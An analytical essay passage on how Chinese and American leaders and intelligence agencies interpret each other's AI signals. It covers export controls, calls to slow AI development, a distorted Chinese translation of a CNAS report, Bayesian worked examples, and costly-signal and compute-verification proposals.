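In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University divides U.S. technology controls on China into three stages. The first Trump administration tried to keep American technology from particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration targeted whatever limits how capable a Chinese model can be, including memory chips and manufacturing equipment. The second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American AI. Cai concludes that all three administrations regarded China as America's most important competitor in the field. The Biden administration described its approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but Cai observes that the controls kept expanding to cover more technologies.

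Nearly all of this evidence consists of American actions. Cai says little about the presidents' characters or what they told Xi, so her reasoning is close to what the behavior thesis predicts. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the Fudan centre where she is deputy director, also emphasizes American actions in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The analysis describes a "dual-track approach" in which Washington restricts advanced chips while promoting complete packages of American AI abroad.

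Cai also explains American policy by the jobs of the departments that make it. Defence and intelligence officials think about worst cases, she says, while the Commerce Department has to consider whether controls will make American companies lose their markets. She warns against sorting departments into hawks and doves. Her account is more sophisticated than one of a single American will to contain China, and much like the one Schub found in presidents' briefing papers.

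American plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) get less attention than one might expect. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays that CISS published in June, does not mention the proposal, though such a programme ought to alarm a rival and one of the essays is about the two countries' paths to AGI. In that essay, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University follows American policy from a 2016 White House report to the Genesis Mission, a 2025 order to use advanced models in national research programmes. Lu may have thought an advisory commission's recommendation mattered less than presidents' orders. It is not known whether anyone told Xi about the proposal.

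Lu argues that the United States pursues AGI through ever better models, while China treats AI as infrastructure to spread through its economy. He writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly put forward the concept of AGI, and Chan told Congress that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. A Politburo statement in April 2023 did call for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, but the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. If Lu and Chan are right, Chinese leaders might find an American AGI project wasteful and not very threatening, or they might find it more threatening because China would have nothing equivalent if it succeeded.

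Spending on data centres is equally open to interpretation. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in total in 2026, according to Chan, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. Lu sees the Stargate data centre project as the base for the next generation of American models. Cai cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States was about 23 times China's in 2025, but warns that it leaves out Chinese government money. She also attributes Americans' protests against data centres to worries about electricity bills, water and noise. A Chinese analyst could therefore cite the investment to argue that America was pulling ahead, or the protests to argue that it was in trouble.

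Chinese coverage of new American models is partly about who may use them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company had to disable them worldwide. Days later the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026) reports that Chinese state media used the contrast to portray Beijing as the champion of openness. Scholars at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance treat American complaints about copying similarly. Their *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, a "widely accepted industry technique".

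Official media also cover what American intelligence agencies publish. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) calls the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment "hysterical" and connects it to a campaign that offered influencers $5,000 for TikTok videos about the Chinese threat. The article makes a minor error by attributing to the 2026 assessment the 2025 edition's wording that China wants to be the most influential AI power by 2030. More importantly, it presents the assessment as part of a publicity effort to justify export controls and gives readers no reason to think that American analysts believe what they wrote.

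Some scholars draw less hostile conclusions. Xiao Qian of CISS writes that the idea of winning an AI race now dominates American policy debates, but that the Chinese and American experts she has met share many fears. She worries that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. Her milder view could come from those meetings, or people with milder views may be more willing to spend years attending them.

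Qi Haotian of Peking University is gloomier about military AI. He says the two countries' situation is worse than a security dilemma, because neither starts out satisfied and each hopes new technology will change things in its favour. In Yarhi-Milo's terms, he is saying that neither country is a status quo power. This is an unusually direct judgement about intentions, and it includes his own government.

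### The American calls to slow down

People in the American AI industry called for slower development several times between July and November 2026. Beijing responded most visibly to an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September. He argued that the industry should slow down because AI might soon escape human control. He also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, writing that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the United States ...".

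Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also criticised the essay.

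Chinese readers could learn what Amodei had proposed. Guancha's (观察者网) *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) sets out his three steps: outside safety evaluations, common standards among leading companies in democracies, and then coordination between governments with different political systems. It also reports that he wanted strict verification of any deal with China. But its headline is a complaint that Americans insist on dragging China into the debate over whether to slow AI, and most of the article covers what he wrote about China. One of the few other Americans it quotes is David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who said that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down on their own. Scholars of signalling would say much the same, since publishing an essay costs a company far less than delaying a product.

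Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, accepts that Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the danger from AI. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), whose title calls Amodei's proposed slowdown of frontier AI a cage for Chinese AI, he argues that Amodei has an equally sincere second aim. In Hu's view, American companies need to get their own systems under control and stop losing customers to cheap Chinese models. Hu takes the risks of AI agents fairly seriously. He says that almost everyone he knows who uses the agent OpenClaw has put it on a separate computer so that it can't steal their bank passwords.

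Hu's reading of the China passages is fair. Amodei said that, at least in the near term, a slowdown should preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, so a Chinese official who concluded that the plan would keep China behind understood it correctly.

Other commentators went further. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times article by Qi (2026), Chinese experts said that Americans who wanted to slow down AI and Americans who refused to had the same goal of containing China. Probably nothing an American could say about the pace of AI would count against this theory. The subjective credibility hypothesis describes leaders who reason this way, fitting each new signal to what they already believe. But these experts were speaking to a state newspaper, where this conclusion was politically safe, and their own views may be more complicated.

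Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said that people in China probably feel the risks of AI much less strongly than people in the American industry do, according to 快科技's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. He said Chinese developers should catch up first and would feel the same way once their models were advanced enough. He did not accuse the Americans of anything. Huawei has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the chips those developers would need, but his explanation is plausible and easier to test than a theory of containment. If he is right, Chinese developers should start to sound more like Amodei as their models improve.

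Castillo and Chan mention a recent article in which the head of the MSS called for China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. This doesn't show that he agrees with Amodei. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Remler points out that an official Chinese framework from 2025 lists "challenges to existing social order" among AI's safety risks. The minister, whose job includes suppressing dissent, may have had that sort of risk in mind.

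### A CNAS report in Chinese

American reports can reach Chinese readers in partial translation, as Remler's report for CNAS did. Remler, who previously worked on AI policy at the State Department, published the report in June 2026. He argues that Chinese AI threatens American security mainly because of the party that controls it. The translation, 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), appeared on the business news site Huxiu on 2 September and came from the WeChat account of *Wenhua Zongheng*, a Chinese journal of ideas.

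According to the headline, American hawks have made a rare admission of losing on two fronts, although Remler does not admit this. The journal's editors begin their preface with China's hopes that AI will help every industry and the developing world. They then say that the United States has long used its control of software, payments and satellite navigation as a weapon, and that cheap Chinese AI threatens this monopoly. In their view, the various "security threats" in the report are ultimately meant to lobby the American government to suppress China. They warn that the text does not represent objective facts, but recommend it as a guide to how Americans think.

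The translation changes some passages but follows many others closely, including unflattering ones. It keeps Remler's judgement that Chinese models trail the best American ones and his finding that DeepSeek's R1 refuses fewer harmful requests.

| Subject | Remler's report | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| The party's aims | A chapter on why AI matters to the Communist Party | Omitted |
| Censorship, surveillance, propaganda and espionage | A long section | Omitted |
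| AI contracts | 70% of the winners in data on Chinese military procurement were non-traditional suppliers | 70% of winners worldwide were non-traditional suppliers |
| Coding tests | Scores for Chinese and American models | The same scores, and a remark that the gap is gradually narrowing |
| Biology | Chinese systems are "increasingly useful for relevant tasks" | Chinese systems may rival America's in bioweapons capability |
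| AI in scientific research | A quotation from Xi | The same quotation, with no speaker |
| American forces in Iran | Claude reportedly helped to select targets | The same |

The 70% figure on contracts comes from CSET's research on what the Chinese military buys. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one of the military's AI contracts, and found that state-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the military still led. Remler used the 70% as evidence that private AI companies are increasingly working for the Chinese military, but a small change in the Chinese version turned it into a claim about procurement around the world. The Chinese version keeps the passage about Claude and Iran, so its readers learn that American forces use AI to choose targets but hardly anything about what Chinese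 forces do with it.

Not every change flatters China. The line about bioweapons is more alarming than the original, and a translator who only wanted to protect China's image probably wouldn't have written it. It may be a mistake or an attempt to make the American author look hysterical. The remark about the narrowing gap is easier to explain as protecting China's image, especially since the Chinese version omits a Zhipu co-founder's comment that the gap might be widening.

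The omissions also change what Remler seems to want. He objects to Chinese AI because of how the Communist Party could use it against its own people and other countries. With the party left out, he reads as an American who objects to Chinese factories becoming more efficient and Chinese software selling well. Anyone who read only the Chinese text could reasonably conclude that Washington opposes China's development itself, and that no change in Chinese behaviour would satisfy it.

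The hostility comes from Remler's own writing, however. He writes that the most effective policies "degrade China's overall capacity to develop and use AI". In a commentary published by CNAS (2026) in August, he urged the United States to "go on offense" against Chinese AI developers. "Suppression" is a fair word for what he proposes, but it is less fair to treat one researcher's proposals as the American government's plan. The House committees risked a similar error when they quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy as evidence of Beijing's strategy.

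None of this shows what Xi or his advisers read. Censors in China would probably have stopped the journal from printing the section on surveillance, whatever its editors thought of it. Officials have English-speaking staff and internal bulletins, and their translators have good reason to be accurate. The distorted version matters more for people outside that small circle, such as company managers, local officials and academics who don't work on the United States. Some of them will later advise leaders or become leaders.

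### Whether leaders and agencies differ in China

Yarhi-Milo's comparison of leaders with agencies needs records of how each reasoned, and only fragments are available for China. In March 2023, five months after Biden's main chip controls, Xi said publicly that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. This was a leader's judgement about American intentions, but he did not explain how he had reached it. No Chinese agency's internal assessment of American AI is public, so Xi's judgement cannot be compared with one.

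China's leaders and intelligence agencies are probably less split than Washington's. Once Xi has said that the United States wants to contain China, analysts know which conclusion is safe. He has remade the MSS through purges and political campaigns, and has brought science policy under a party commission. Jost's account of Mao's last years shows how far such pressure can go. Agencies under this pressure would still collect their own data, but they would use it to support the leader's view. An outsider who read their reports would see that they agreed with Xi but could not tell who had persuaded whom.

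The 2020 CICIR report brought Xi bad news, but it is weak evidence against this. Its warning that foreigners are hostile fits what Xi believes about the West, and it does not say that he caused the hostility. A better test of candour would be a report saying that American chip controls were a response to China's own military plans, or that Amodei's fear of losing control of AI was justified and China should slow down too.

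The opposing argument is based on the work that agencies do. Yarhi-Milo's organizational expertise hypothesis is about routines and skills, which don't depend much on elections. People who spend their careers counting foreign patents will probably think patents are important, whoever governs them. China's scientific intelligence system is the kind of organisation the hypothesis describes. CSET found that it puts "a premium on metrics", employs specialists in every relevant field and has more than a dozen professional journals. Garthoff's account of Soviet leaders and the KGB also provides some support, because the two disagreed about the United States even though contradicting the leadership was dangerous there too.

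This argument has two weak points. First, ISTIC and its sister institutes follow foreign science mostly to help China catch up, and an organisation can do that very well without ever asking what the United States intends. Second, if China's leaders rely on scientific intelligence, as CSET reports, they are unlike Reagan. The split might then be smaller in China because the leaders look at the agencies' numbers rather than because of fear.

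Published articles can't show whether fear or expertise matters most in shaping internal reports. Censors review what CICIR's scholars publish, so the scholars would agree with Xi in print whether or not they did in their secret reports. Internal reports on a single event could settle the question, for instance if the MSS and ISTIC had each written about the same American model. If fear matters most, both should reach Xi's conclusion regardless of their data. If expertise matters most, the MSS should argue from its sources and ISTIC from its papers and patents, and they might well disagree.

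## How one AI event can read differently to a leader and an agency

A leader and an agency can disagree about a rival even when both have seen the same evidence and nobody is afraid to speak. Under Bayes' rule, a conclusion depends on both what an observer believed beforehand and how much weight they give each new piece of evidence, so two observers who start with the same beliefs can still reach opposite conclusions if they weigh the evidence differently.

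### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a president and an intelligence agency want to know whether a rival government plans to use AI to dominate other countries. Both initially put the chance at 50%. The rival's leader then assures the president in person that he has no such plan, and his country begins a large expansion of its data centres.

As in the Iran example, each observer starts with odds that the rival seeks dominance and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each event. This ratio is the chance that a rival seeking dominance would act this way, divided by the chance that any other rival would. The odds rise if the ratio is above one and fall if it is below one.

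The president found the assurance convincing. She thinks a rival seeking dominance would have been only a third as likely to give it as one that wasn't, so her ratio is 1/3. The agency thinks liars give assurances almost as readily as honest people do, so its ratio is 1/1.1. For the data centres, the president's ratio is 1.2, because she thinks most large economies are building them. The agency's is 3, because it thinks a rival seeking dominance would be three times as likely to build on this scale.

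| | President | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of dominance | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| Ratio for the assurance | 1/3 | 1/1.1 |
| Odds after the assurance | 0.33 (25%) | 0.91 (48%) |
| Ratio for the data centres | 1.2 | 3 |
| Final odds | 0.40 (29%) | 2.73 (73%) |

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one, so the president's 0.40 becomes 0.40 ÷ 1.40, or about 29%.

The leader now thinks the rival is probably harmless, but her agency thinks it is probably dangerous. Another report on the data centres would do little to change her mind, because she already knows about them. The agency would have to explain why a peaceful country would be unlikely to build so many.

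### When a disagreement shows bias

Both observers applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule doesn't determine which likelihood ratios they should use. The president may have heard something in the meeting that her analysts didn't, and the analysts may know that an army contractor is putting up the buildings.

The president and the agency started from the same estimate but disagree about how likely each kind of rival is to send the signal. Their different reactions seem to fail Yarhi-Milo's test of rational learning, but the test works only when people agree on both. At least one of them must have the ratio of those likelihoods wrong, but that mistake isn't necessarily irrational.

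Inconsistency in how an agency treats opposite events is better evidence of bias. Suppose the agency got its ratio of 3 by assuming that a rival seeking dominance would expand its data centres 60% of the time and any other rival 20% of the time. The chances of not expanding are then 40% and 80%, which gives a ratio of 1/2. If the rival cancelled the expansion, the agency's estimate of the chance that it seeks dominance should fall from 50% to 33%. Analysts who would dismiss the cancellation as a trick are giving the expansion too much weight.

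The same goes for the president. If she thinks a rival seeking dominance would give the assurance 30% of the time and any other rival 90% of the time, a refusal should raise her estimate of the probability that this rival seeks dominance from 50% to 88%. She should take little comfort from the assurance if a refusal would not worry her.

Another sign of bias is counting the same evidence twice. A leader willing to lie at one summit would probably lie at the next two, so the later assurances add very little. If the president counted all three assurances separately, at a ratio of 1/3 each, the president's estimate would fall to 4%. The agency would make the same mistake if it treated the buildings, the power contract and the chip order for one site as three separate warnings, which would raise its estimate to 96%.

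Observers can also check their ratios against experience. The lie-detection figures that Bond and DePaulo compiled justify a ratio of only about 1/1.15 for an impression of sincerity, which is close to the agency's figure and far from the president's. She could still defend 1/3 if the assurance came with something a liar would struggle to provide, such as a secret she could verify.

### Which AI signals move which observer

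Real AI signals vary in how vivid they are and how much they cost, but price can be a misleading guide to credibility. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a credible signal need only be costly for a dishonest sender. A data centre may cost billions of dollars and still be a poor signal, because a country that wants dominance and a country that wants better software pay the same price and get the same computers.

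The last column of this table is a prediction from Yarhi-Milo's thesis, which nobody has tested on AI. A leader's own theories can lead them to read an event differently than the table predicts.

| Signal | Vividness | Cost to a dishonest sender | Observer it is likely to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance at a summit | High | Almost none | Leader |
| Public release of a model | High if the leader tries it or markets fall; low as a table of test scores | Some lost secrets and sales | Both, but mostly about capabilities |
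| Chip purchases and data-centre construction | Low | A high price, which buys something useful | Agency |
| Policy document | Low | Low, unless officials act on it | Agency, or a leader whose theory it fits |

A decision not to release a model can also be a signal. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided to keep from the public because it could carry out cyberattacks. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company gave selected partners access so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. A foreign leader would probably hear that an American company had built a hacking tool too dangerous to sell, while an agency could search the document for measurements. Either might admire the restraint, or worry that America's friends now had something their own country lacked. Since a private company gave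 up the sales, the decision is weak evidence of the American government's intentions.

Chip purchases lead observers to focus on what China could do. CNAS (2026) argued in May that chips exported to China expand the computing power that the Communist Party can use against American interests. This is true whatever the party intends, so it may be a good reason to restrict exports, but it is not evidence that the party plans to use the computing power that way.

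Policy documents are a useful guide to a government's plans, even though they are easy to publish. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China’s Intentions* notes that official documents and speeches can clarify the party's priorities and coordinate action across the party and the state. A government that published a false plan to fool foreigners would risk misdirecting its own officials. China's stated goal of leading in AI by 2030 therefore deserves more weight than a friendly remark at a banquet, though it doesn't show what China would do with the lead.

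Scholars disagree about how far to rely on such texts. *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) debates an article that found consistent intentions in Chinese statements. One objection is that Beijing has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have stayed the same. If so, an agency that kept counting would notice a change that a reader of speeches would miss.

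### Four ways to pay for an AI signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies the four kinds of costly signal to military AI, to American promotion of "democratic AI" and to companies' releases of language models. It suggests many measures but does not show that they would convince Beijing or Washington. Patell and Guest examine the same four kinds in the hardest case, where one country expects AI to give it overwhelming power, and find that some might work much better than others.

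A government can commit itself to limits on military AI by voting for them in an international body. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries might want to punish the United States but be too weak by then.

CSET's examples of sunk costs include licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms. These requirements impose the same burden whether or not the government later turns aggressive, so an aggressive government would willingly accept them to look restrained.

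Installment costs, such as years of continued verification of AI systems, have the same weakness. They might still suit an agency, which would receive data regularly and notice if it stopped.

Reducible costs are more promising. The interpretable models that CSET suggests may cost more to develop, but a developer could recoup some of the expense by finding faults sooner. Patell and Guest suggest, more drastically, that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips, so the United States would lose little if it stayed peaceful and far more if it did not.

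The plan has obvious problems. A country made enormously rich by AI might not mind losing the chips, or might take them back by force. The paper also says Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

Unintended signals can also hurt the governments that send them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner point out that American talk of democratic AI may invite accusations of hypocrisy and offend partners who don't share democratic values.

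### Whether computing power reveals intentions

Data centres, like the models they run, have many possible uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that a single computing cluster may support permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. It compares the cluster to a biotechnology fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

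The worked example shows how much this matters. The agency assumed that a rival seeking dominance would expand its data centres 60% of the time and any other rival 20% of the time. Those figures ignored customers. Suppose that commercial demand alone gives any country a 75% chance of expanding, whatever its government wants. A country then fails to expand only if it has neither a commercial reason nor a strategic one, so the chances of expansion become

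*rival seeking dominance: 1 − (0.25 × 0.40) = 90%*

*any other rival: 1 − (0.25 × 0.80) = 80%.*

The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.1, which lowers the agency's final estimate from 73% to 51%. An agency that learned its methods by studying missile silos could easily make this mistake, because silos have no commercial customers.

If the president also gives the assurance only the weight that the lie-detection experiments support, 1/1.15, her final estimate is 51% too. The two observers now agree because they learned little from either event.

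In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers are always in roughly this position. Only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force against a major rival, and those people can lie. Great powers rarely make large arms cuts, because cuts could leave them vulnerable. Buying defensive weapons does not reassure rivals either, because states have been unable to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, as the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 showed. Even a state that knew its rival's present intentions could not know its future ones, because new leaders or technology might change them.

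The argument about the future is particularly strong for AI, because a government may not have decided what it would do with a system that nobody has built yet. If it hasn't, even a perfect spy could not find out.

Rosato is less convincing about combining clues. In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book, he rejects the view that many weak clues can together give a reliable answer. But a clue can be compatible with both good and bad intentions and still be more likely under one of them. Ten independent clues, each 1.3 times as likely to come from a peaceful rival as from a hostile one, would lower the estimated probability that the rival is hostile from 50% to 7%.

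He reasonably replies that states have strong incentives to misrepresent their plans. If a government controls all ten clues, it can fake them together, so they should count as little more than one. Observers would do better to look for clues that a government can't easily stage, such as what thousands of engineers are working on.

In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Charles Glaser separates states that want security from "greedy" ones, and treats what a state knows about its rival's motives as one of the main influences on its strategy. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) explains that the standard response to a greedy state is deterrence, including stronger military advantages, but that policymakers facing an insecure state have to account for the security dilemma.

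Some arming choices can help distinguish a greedy state from one that wants only security. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If the state needs the weapons for its security, buying them is little evidence of greed. Buying far more than it needs is stronger evidence, and giving up weapons that a conqueror would want is evidence against it.

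This test is hard to apply to total computing power because nobody can say how much a country needs to be safe. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has about a fourteenth of the capacity of the largest American site, which hardly looks excessive. Size alone is also a poor sign of greed, because it would make the United States look much greedier than China, even though American companies are mostly building to sell services.

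AI is also a hard case under Glaser's account of the security dilemma. He told GW Research (2011) that the dilemma can be particularly severe when a state preparing to defend itself looks like one preparing to attack, and worse still when attacking is relatively easy. Software that finds security flaws fits this description well, since people can use the same discovery to repair a system or break into it.

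Rosato is therefore probably right about compute totals, and Glaser about narrower choices that make little commercial sense. A government would reveal more by keeping its best clusters for the army while paying customers waited than by buying more chips. It would also reveal more by building large numbers of autonomous landing craft, or by verifiably choosing not to build them when it could.

Even informative restraint may be too dangerous for a peaceful state to attempt. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, all states have reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals very little about a state's motives. Yoder similarly argues that honest states often hesitate to send cooperative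 signals that leave them vulnerable. If China refused to limit its computing power, it might only be afraid of falling further behind.

### Reassuring both audiences

A government that wants to reassure a rival has to persuade both a leader who trusts personal impressions and an intelligence agency that trusts what it can count. The INF Treaty offered something to both. Reagan met Gorbachev in person and got his signature, and American inspectors could watch the missiles being destroyed.

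The nearest AI equivalent might be the kind of agreement Daley considers. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power, and monitors would check the records. If two leaders announced the agreement side by side, each would have the other's personal promise, and their agencies would have figures to track for years.

But monitors who checked the records could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict the monitors, the restrictions leave doubts about cheating, and critics use those doubts to demand more access. The figures could also mislead an agency, since developers can make an existing model more capable without a new training run by letting it reason for longer.

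Satisfying the technical experts would not settle the matter for leaders. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt was acceptable, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban.

The same event can easily reassure a leader but not an intelligence agency, or the reverse. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September lets each leader point to the other's good will, but analysts have nothing to measure until somebody uses it. In November the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before Trump spoke warmly of Xi in Shenzhen. The remarks may have reassured Xi while his ministries planned around the controls, though no public evidence shows how either reacted.

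CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* advises governments to consider how and through which channels they reveal a capability, and notes that messages from government and industry are more powerful when coupled. If a president promises restraint while American executives talk about winning the race, a suspicious listener can choose to believe the executives.

Measures designed for experts can also alarm leaders. Patell and Guest suggest closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI. A Chinese analyst might see this as a limit on the president, while Xi might mainly notice that the Americans expect to have such weapons. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk. A leader who is already hostile may also explain away a concession that satisfies the analysts, since Kertzer and colleagues found that costly signals mostly reassure the people who least need reassurance.

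The two audiences may also draw different lessons from a narrow agreement. China might accept limits on AI in nuclear weapons because its plans are generally peaceful, or only because it fears an accident. Yoder argues that such ambiguity makes reassurance harder, because one state can't tell which of the other's goals explains its cooperation. A leader who judges the other leader's character might take the agreement as a good sign about Taiwan as well, while an agency that follows each weapon separately would be less likely to do so.

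Timing adds to the difficulty because a leader's trust may be quicker to win but lasts only while the leader is in power, whereas an agency keeps its files and many of its analysts. Gorbachev had four summits to win Reagan over, but Reagan had left office by the time the American agencies began to revise their estimates of Soviet aims in mid-1989.
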